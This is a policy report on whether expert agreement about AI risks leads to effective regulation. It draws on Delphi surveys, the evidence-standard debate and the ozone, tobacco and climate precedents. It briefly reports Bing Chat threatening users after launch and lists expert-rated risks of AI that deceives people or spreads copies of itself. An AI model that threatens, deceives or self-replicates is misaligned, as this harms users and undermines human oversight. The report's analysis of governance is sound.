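# How consensus on AI risks translates into regulatory action

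## What counts as consensus, as regulation and as an effective rule

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official agreements that governments use to try to control how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots and software agents. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, scientists, executives and ministers have publicly agreed that such models carry serious risks, including cyberattacks and the loss of human control. These warnings have led to laws in some cases but only to promises in others.

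Whether consensus on AI risks leads to effective regulation depends partly on what people mean by "consensus", "regulation" and "effective". A minister who says that experts agree may mean that they think a danger is real, or that they support a particular remedy. People loosely use "regulation" for both a company's promise to test its models and a law that requires it to do so. A law that every company obeys may still not reduce the danger.

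### Three kinds of agreement

Expert consensus is measured or declared agreement among specialists. They may agree that a risk exists, on how likely and severe it is, or on what to do about it. Agreement on one of these does not imply agreement on the others.

In May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy and gave no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%. Prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views" on the degree of risk, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts.

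Researchers use surveys that ask for numbers to find out how large experts think a risk is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. The 272 participants considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. The 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual estimates can differ by much more. When the experts were asked to pick the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came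 top, but only 26.8% chose it. The experts regarded nearly every risk on the list as dangerous but gave no clear answer about which to tackle first, which a legislature with time for only one bill would want to know.

Agreement on remedies is harder to interpret. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, even the lowest-rated safety measure had a feasibility rating of 91%. But an expert can consider a measure feasible and still oppose a law requiring it. The Delphi panel lowered its estimate for weapons and cyberattacks to 12% when assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The panel largely agreed on who should act, assigning the highest responsibility to developers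 of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Agreement among governments is different because governments bargain. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues review decades of research on environmental treaties and similar arrangements. They report that states negotiate obligations that suit their interests and stay out of agreements that would hurt them, and that advocates who meet strong opposition may settle for joint research or goals that carry no obligations. A text such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety is therefore good evidence of what all its signatories could accept, but weaker evidence of what each believes or intends to do.

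Governments sometimes act before the science is settled. The negotiations to protect the ozone layer, for example, succeeded while scientists were still uncertain. Shared knowledge still seems to help. Mitchell and colleagues describe a comparison of international environmental regimes in which agreed knowledge was associated with effectiveness more often than any other factor was. This is only a correlation, and it comes from a field where people can usually measure the pollutant. More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report to give governments a similar shared basis for AI, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes.

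### The steps from warning to result

Between a warning and a reduction in harm lie eight steps, and a risk can stall at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Someone notices that AI can cause a particular harm | Companies keep incidents private; the harm is hard to measure |
| 2. Expert agreement | Specialists converge on whether the risk is real, how large it is and what would help | Thin evidence; unclear definitions; interested parties who spread doubt |
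| 3. Political agenda | Ministers or legislators give the problem their time | Other problems crowd it out; no victims are visible |
| 4. Adoption | A government or legislature approves a rule | Lobbying; a veto; fear of falling behind other countries |
| 5. Specification | Officials or standards bodies turn general terms into tests, thresholds and deadlines | Delay; vague wording; regulated firms shape the details in their own favour |
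| 6. Compliance | Firms change what they do | Cost; firms that meet only the letter of the rule |
| 7. Enforcement | An authority checks on firms and penalises breaches | Too little legal power, staff or access to the models |
| 8. Lower harm | Fewer people suffer the harm, or suffer it less badly | The rule addresses a minor cause; the harm moves to models or users outside it |

The trouble can begin at the first step, when companies don't disclose problems with their AI systems. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how Microsoft's AI search assistant, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, because an engineer's written warning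 can later be used against them in court.

Much of the literature on the later steps goes back to a 1973 book, *Implementation*, by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. They studied a federal programme in Oakland, California, that had political support in Washington but disappointed in practice. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, gives their diagnosis as "the complexity of joint action": many participants had to approve each stage and then keep to their agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky compared this to multiplying probabilities. If each of the eight steps above had an 80% chance of success, independently of the rest, a warning would have about a 17% chance of getting through all of them.

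Later scholars found the analogy too pessimistic, because people who fail at a step can try again or bundle several approvals into one. A second attempt at every step, with the same odds, would raise that 17% to about 72%. The real chances are unknown and not independent, so the arithmetic only illustrates why strong agreement at step two is a poor predictor of what happens at step eight, and why persistence matters. The steps also don't always come in order. A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that puts a problem on the political agenda, can produce a rule before experts have agreed.

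### Instruments, and two kinds of rule

Governments can act on a risk with several instruments, which differ mainly in who must obey them:

- A declaration is a joint statement of aims. It usually creates no legal duties.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no authority can enforce as law.
- A technical standard sets out in detail how to test, document or secure a system. Firms may ignore it unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory.
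- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it can place duties on companies and set penalties. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 belong here.
- An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It rests on powers that the president already has, and the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI.

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce. Mitchell and colleagues report that a more binding, precise or ambitious treaty may deter more states from joining, but tends to produce larger changes in behaviour among those that do. A strict agreement among a few countries can therefore be the better choice if they cause most of the problem, and a declaration with many signatories can be better if they don't.

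Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. They compare this to food regulation, where banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. In AI, process rules can require developers to register a model with the government, report incidents or publish risk assessments. A substantive rule might forbid a use of AI or the release of a model with a certain dangerous ability. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists proposals that go as far as licensing and permanent pauses on development.

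Substantive rules generally need more agreement than process rules. A ban is hard to defend unless people broadly accept that the danger is large, whereas a duty to report can rest on the much weaker claim that the danger deserves watching. But a process rule reduces harm only indirectly, when someone uses the information it produces or a firm behaves better because others are watching. A duty to test a model before release can be either kind of rule. It is a process rule if the firm may release the model whatever the result, and a substantive rule if an authority can stop the release.

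### Three tests of an effective rule

To be effective, a rule must cover the systems, firms and uses that create the risk, make firms or users act differently than they otherwise would, and reduce harm. Scholars of international agreements use a similar scheme. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness*, for example, compares the ozone and climate regimes by their "output", "outcome" and "impact".

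Anyone can begin to test a rule's coverage by reading it. It is harder to judge whether the rule has changed conduct, because a government or company may accept and then fulfil an obligation that requires almost nothing new of it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how developers plan to manage the risks of more capable models. If a law then requires such frameworks, full compliance by those twelve would be weak evidence that the law had changed anything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking at the laggards, whose improvement has fewer other explanations.

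Harm, too, needs a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe a measure that makes the comparison explicit. It uses the result without the rule (NR), the actual result (AP) and the best result the parties could have achieved together (CO):

effectiveness = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Suppose a country would suffer 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year without a rule, suffers 70 with it, and could at best have cut them to 40. The rule scores (70 − 100) / (40 − 100), or 0.5, meaning it achieved half of the possible reduction. Researchers can count only the 70. They have to estimate the other two figures, and different estimates lead to different verdicts. Most statistical studies of the European agreements on cross-border air pollution have found little effect on emissions. Case studies of international environmental agreements more often find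 at least moderate success, perhaps because they examine influence on particular countries, while the statistical studies average over all members.

Rare disasters make the third test harder still, because there may be none to count. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Yet nine safe flights are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 28% on each flight. There is even less evidence to go on for AI. If the Delphi panel's averages are accurate and a rule cut the five-year chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12%, five years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 88% with the rule and 79% without it. Such a period would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the rule worked. Detecting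 the difference by ordinary statistical standards would take about 260 independent five-year periods with the rule and another 260 without it. Researchers instead study conduct, near misses and smaller, more frequent harms, and have to assume that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe, which they cannot observe directly.

### One risk through the steps: AI help with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are an easier case because they happen often. The latest International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, already described criminal groups and state-linked attackers using general-purpose AI, mainly to prepare attacks. The Delphi panel placed the wider category of weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. Governments agreed as well. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would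 transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The executive order that the US administration issued on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is formally a voluntary process rule. Under the order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is aimed at the models most capable in cyber operations and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

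An official told CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, that the detailed framework was complete, but the government had still not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models it covers among the unknowns. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge its coverage or check whether companies comply. Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that a scheme can be voluntary on paper but feel compulsory to the firms concerned.

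On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illicitly sell access to commercial models. The attackers exploited old weaknesses. The American scheme probably covers only part of this risk, because an early look at the newest frontier models may give defenders time to repair their systems but does little about cheap models already in circulation. The rise does not prove that the scheme failed, since attacks might have risen faster without it. It does show that the risk was still getting worse even though experts and several governments agreed on it and one government acted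 within months.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method follows a risk through all eight steps. Historical precedents show what happened when governments acted early or late on other dangers, though AI may differ from tobacco or pollution in important ways. Surveys measure what experts believe, not how large the risk is, and declarations record what governments are willing to say together. A close reading of legal texts shows what a rule covers and leaves out. Experiments on lawmakers and voters can isolate the effect of an expert's message, but usually on stated opinions and seldom on a real vote. Case studies trace how a particular law came about, but there are few cases to compare. Safety evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, provide some evidence about a model under test conditions and less about the same model in use.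 Checks on compliance come closest to the test of conduct. Direct evidence that a rule has reduced harm is the scarcest, and for the rarest disasters it may never exist.

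## How much evidence should come before a rule: the arguments and three precedents

Legislators rarely know how dangerous a new technology is when they have to decide whether to regulate it. AI makes this problem worse because models improve faster than researchers can study their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

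The evidence is also uneven. According to the same report, researchers have solid data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities. Governments are badly placed to fill these gaps. In *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, Krishnamurthy describes a study of AI regulation which found that companies hold most of the knowledge about AI and that governments have little expertise to design or enforce rules.

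### The case for a high standard of proof

In September 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) while California's governor was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that he vetoed a few days later. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good. They did not say how high the standard should be or which policies count as highly committal.

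The group wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little risk by this measure, while one that corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes may add a lot. The group also criticised the EU's AI Act and Joe Biden's executive order for using computing power to decide which models to cover, since no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds. It proposed a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on how to respond if it does.

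Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, made a more specific argument with Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask what could justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and those of experts differ by orders of magnitude.

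A forecaster's record on other questions is also little help in judging their estimates of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record on elections and wars could therefore be far off about rare disasters without anyone noticing.

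Narayanan and Kapoor draw a political conclusion from this. They write that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because unreliable probabilities count against restrictions only if inaction is the default and the burden of proof lies with those who want to change it. Narayanan and Kapoor do place the burden there, but they base this on a principle about state power rather than a finding about forecasts.

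A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defending probabilities partly because they let others check who predicts AI progress well. That argument doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could check the result. It does work for forecasts that come due within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept if the forecaster defines the outcome clearly.

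### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence should guide policy, but they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. A government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will therefore systematically neglect some risks. One cause of the bias is that companies stay silent about their own failures, and another is that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements by a chatbot and train it not to make them, but subtler prejudices persist in how it describes different groups. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, which found that many of them mainly measure a model's general capability.

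They also worry about money. They cite research in which a large majority of the computer science professors studied had worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article, including a vice-president of Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to read an argument closely, but they don't refute it. The same seventeen listed their affiliations when they wrote about the subject again in 2025, with three new co-authors.

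Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of the people calling for "evidence-based" policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the origin of three quotations, which come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but this shows little about who is right on AI, because people who lack evidence and people who are hiding it both ask for more research.

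Casper and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between substantive rules, such as bans, and process rules, such as duties to report. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule would reduce the uncertainty. They apply this to the dispute over computing power, which they concede is a poor guide to danger. A badly chosen threshold could block harmless products if a law forbids the release of every model above it, but would only mean extra paperwork for some firms if the law just requires them to register those models.

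They propose 15 goals for governments, all meant to produce information without assuming that any particular risk is real:

- A government sets up an institute to study AI risks (1).
- Developers register their frontier models (2) and document the models' basic features and intended behaviour (3).
- They assess the risks themselves (4), have independent experts do the same (5) and report how they plan to reduce the risks (6).
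- They report on how people use the models after release (7), and document their security (8), computing resources (9) and shutdown procedures (10).
- The authorities see this documentation in full and the public sees an edited version (11), and courts may compare a company's documents with those of its competitors (12).
- Labels identify AI-generated content (13), the law protects whistleblowers (14) and developers report serious incidents (15).

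Casper and colleagues then checked how many of these goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil (proposals only) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The United States, Canada and Britain each scored their single point for having an AI institute. Both American half-measures, and one of China's, were only proposals. No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' documents. An institute counts as much as a duty to report incidents, and the count predates state laws such as California's SB 53. It shows how much of one agenda governments had adopted rather than how well they were managing the risks.

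One objection to the 15 goals is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take even the more demanding steps. That makes the goals look manageable, but it also means much of a law's benefit would have to come from binding other companies or from holding these three to their promises. Critics may also fear that reporting duties will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if legislators found the reports persuasive, and that democracies should not shield themselves from information.

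### Where the two sides meet, and where they still differ

The two sides disagree less about reporting than their rhetoric suggests. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues already supported incident reporting and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues complained that the article gave regulators no definite role in any of this. In 2025, the enlarged group was firmer, recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Those proposals cover a good part of the list of 15.

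They still differ over what should come after disclosure. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation called STABL and explains its outlook with a chart. The chart's two axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations take to change. Many AI executives score high on the first axis and low on the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The opposite group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

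The three authors want high standards of proof even though they now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The three authors also plan to produce evidence on the most alarming scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

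Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad set of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Casper and colleagues concentrate on developers and leave open whether the information gathered will one day justify limits on AI itself. The two groups disagree partly about how much a rule aimed at developers can achieve, a question that more reporting by developers would only partly settle.

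### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Suppose a government is considering a costly rule, such as a licence for the most powerful models. Acting now pays if

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance of the harm, H is its size, r is the share of the harm that only early action can prevent, and C is the cost of the rule. If H is $100 billion, r is one half and C is $5 billion, the rule breaks even when p is 10%. If p is 20%, the rule prevents an average of $10 billion in losses, twice its cost. If p is 2%, it prevents an average of $1 billion, which is $4 billion less than it costs.

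Now suppose officials think that 2% and 20% are equally likely to be right. The average is 11%, so the licence is barely worth having. But a reporting rule that costs $0.1 billion and shows within a year which figure is right would let the government adopt the licence only if needed. The table gives the net gain in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If p is 2% | If p is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
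| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the licence now | −4.0 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Require reports, then decide | −0.1 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| Require reports, then decide, but r falls to 0.4 in the meantime | −0.1 | +2.9 | +1.4 |

The last row accounts for the possibility that dangerous models spread during the year of waiting. With these numbers, reporting first is better than acting at once if r is above 0.31. Real reports would be less conclusive. If they pointed to the right figure only four times in five, and r stayed at one half, the average gain would fall from $2.4 billion to $1.5 billion, still three times the gain from acting at once. The case for reporting first is weakest where a single event could make it too late to act, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download and nobody can recall.

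Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 2% and 20% came from. Their objection matters more as the stakes rise. If H is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the licence breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, and nobody can show from a forecaster's record whether the true figure is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person believes. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which would make r negative. Kapoor and colleagues' optimism about resilience can be put in the same terms. If capable models will be available anyway, r is small for any rule aimed at developers, but protecting hospitals and power grids better reduces H whatever p is.

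### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that did not limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFCs by half in stages.

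Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without proof that chlorine chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the science was still speculative at the time. Computer models had given contradictory predictions, and measurements had not found the thinning predicted over the middle latitudes. An expedition to Antarctica identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the ozone loss only in October 1987, a month after the agreement, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988. Governments then tightened the treaty quickly, and the list of controlled substances grew from 8 to more than 90.

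Negotiators did have a shared body of data, which an international research programme led by American agencies had been building since 1984 and which Benedick considers a precondition for the treaty. They also agreed that, if the theory was right, the effects would be global and deadly, and would come within decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "clear scientific consensus on risks" among the conditions for Montreal's success. That is fair if it means consensus on how bad the damage could be, but scientists had not yet settled what was causing the ozone hole.

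The cost-benefit estimates also strongly favoured controls. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024) includes a White House analysis from May 1987 of the costs and benefits of controlling CFCs. Reagan's economic advisers, who had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. Even if they had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. They estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and judged that it was also worth the money.

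The analysis was only part of what settled the matter. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned both the science and the cost, and Reagan overruled them in June 1987. The State Department also argued that if the talks failed, American courts would probably force the government to restrict CFCs at home. American companies would then bear costs that their foreign competitors escaped, so industry would probably be worse off without a treaty.

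Industry also had an alternative to CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. The company still told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company announced that it would phase them out.

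Industry money even helped produce the evidence. When Britain stopped paying its ozone researchers in Antarctica in 1985, the American chemical industry's trade association funded them instead. The association opposed controls, but Benedick says it wanted an answer so that companies could plan. This complicates Casper and colleagues' warning about industry funding, because a company facing years of uncertainty may want to know the truth even if it is costly.

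### Tobacco: proof without strong rules

US tobacco regulation lagged well behind the proof of harm. In January 1964 an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1965 Congress required cigarette packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Cigarette advertising remained on American television and radio until January 1971. The Food and Drug Administration gained clear authority over tobacco products only in 2009, 45 years after the report. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, but taxes, lawsuits, smoking bans and changing attitudes all contributed, and it is hard to separate their effects.

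The tobacco companies fought to keep the question open. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign of delay and later turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." But tobacco is an awkward precedent for their argument. The evidence in 1964 would have met the high standard that Bommasani and colleagues ask for, so it was the industry's political power and the popularity of smoking that held up the rules.

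The 1965 law also shows that a weak rule can block a stronger one. The warning label it introduced is a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, and they think such rules have little downside. But for several years the law also barred federal regulators and the states from requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements. The tobacco industry accepted a mild national rule partly to escape tougher ones. An AI reporting law that overrides stricter state laws could have the same effect, a drawback the worked example above doesn't include.

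Like tobacco companies, AI companies pay for much of the research on their own products. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* draws this parallel but notes that some leading figures in AI publicise the dangers themselves, which tobacco executives did not do. It offers the cynical explanation that these warnings make the companies look like the only people able to solve the problem and so give them more say over their own regulation. The evidence also differs, because researchers could compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers but have no such data on an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Tobacco is a better guide to harms that AI may already be causing on a large scale, such as fraud or damage to users' mental health.

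### Climate change: consensus with weak limits

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science. Four years later they adopted a climate convention with no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement obliges nearly every country to submit a plan but lets each one choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. By 2021 the IPCC considered it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

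In 2001 Benedick attributed the contrast with ozone partly to the state of the science. Nobody doubted that greenhouse gases would eventually do great damage, he said, but scientists could not say when, where or how badly. He also thought some campaigners had harmed their cause in the late 1980s by exaggerating how soon disaster would come, because the public lost interest when the following summers were normal. Both explanations are now less convincing, because binding limits have remained weak even as the science has become firmer and the damage easier to see. The cost of replacing fossil fuels, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, probably explains more.

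This precedent should worry people who expect agreement among AI experts to be enough. The agreement among climate scientists may still have helped. Many countries have passed their own climate laws, and subsidies helped make solar power and batteries cheap. Emissions might have grown faster without the science.

### What differed, and what AI has in common with each case

| | Ozone | Tobacco | Climate change | Frontier AI |
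|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within a few years | None that satisfied most smokers | Expensive for decades, now often cheap | No safe model with all the same abilities |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | A few large companies | Almost every country and industry | Few at the frontier, many more using open models |
| Cost of strict limits | Small next to the benefits | High for the companies, low for most others | High across the economy | Disputed; high for the leading companies |
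| Visibility of the harm | A sudden hole in satellite images | Common deaths, decades after people start smoking | Gradual, and hard to trace in any one disaster | Clear for fraud and cyberattacks, absent for catastrophe |

Ozone had the advantage in nearly every row of the table, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered most, and three famous cases are a small sample. But they show that more certainty about a danger does not reliably bring stricter rules. Governments accepted binding cuts in CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, yet they have avoided comparable limits on greenhouse gases long after scientists established that these emissions are warming the climate.

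AI most resembles the ozone case in that only a small number of companies are at the frontier, so a few governments could supervise them. The similarity fades once others copy a model's abilities or release a comparable model for anyone to download. A treaty can also list CFCs by name, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to this clearly defined scope. An AI treaty would have to define dangerous abilities that keep changing and often have good uses too. For example, the ability to find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both to people who want to repair the software and to people who want to attack it.

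Substitutes exist for some uses of AI but not for the technology as a whole. A company can withhold a model's most dangerous biological knowledge and still sell a good assistant for writing or programming. It can't easily do this when customers are paying for the dangerous skill itself. Rules on narrow abilities may therefore follow the ozone pattern, while limits on general progress look more like climate policy, with large costs now and a strong incentive for each country to wait for others to act first.

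*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The ozone treaty took 13 years from hypothesis to signature, which governments at the time considered fast. The same period, counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, would end in late 2035.

The procedure that governments used in Montreal may be easier to copy than the conditions that favoured them. They started with a partial cut, set up expert panels to review the science regularly, and tightened the limits as evidence came in. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to new chemicals, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could include all of these, and regular reviews would suit people who disagree about the size of the risk. But each review would have to keep up with models that may change several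 times a year, and governments would still have to be willing to act on the findings.

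## What surveys and joint reports show about expert agreement

Expert reviews can guide regulators only if the experts agree on something. Some researchers have looked for agreement about AI by surveying experts individually and comparing their answers, while others have brought experts together to write a joint report.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The participants in Saeri and colleagues' 2026 Delphi study came from 37 countries. Each had spent at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government agency, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 24 risks came from a catalogue that condenses more than 1,700 dangers described in earlier work, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

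The experts answered three online questionnaires, in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third, the researchers showed them charts of all the answers and the reasons other experts had given. This can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently, while leaving genuine ones in place. 214 experts completed the three rounds.

To judge severity, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. The points they gave the top level were their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. That level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The experts divided the points twice, once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming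 that governments and companies took pragmatic measures.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores, which take all five levels of harm into account.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
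| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself) | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others) | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation (AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands) | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
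| False information (AI misleads people unintentionally) | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order of these five risks means little, because the intervals overlap and the severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. Pragmatic measures lowered the average for every risk on the list, but five stayed above 10%: three of those in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

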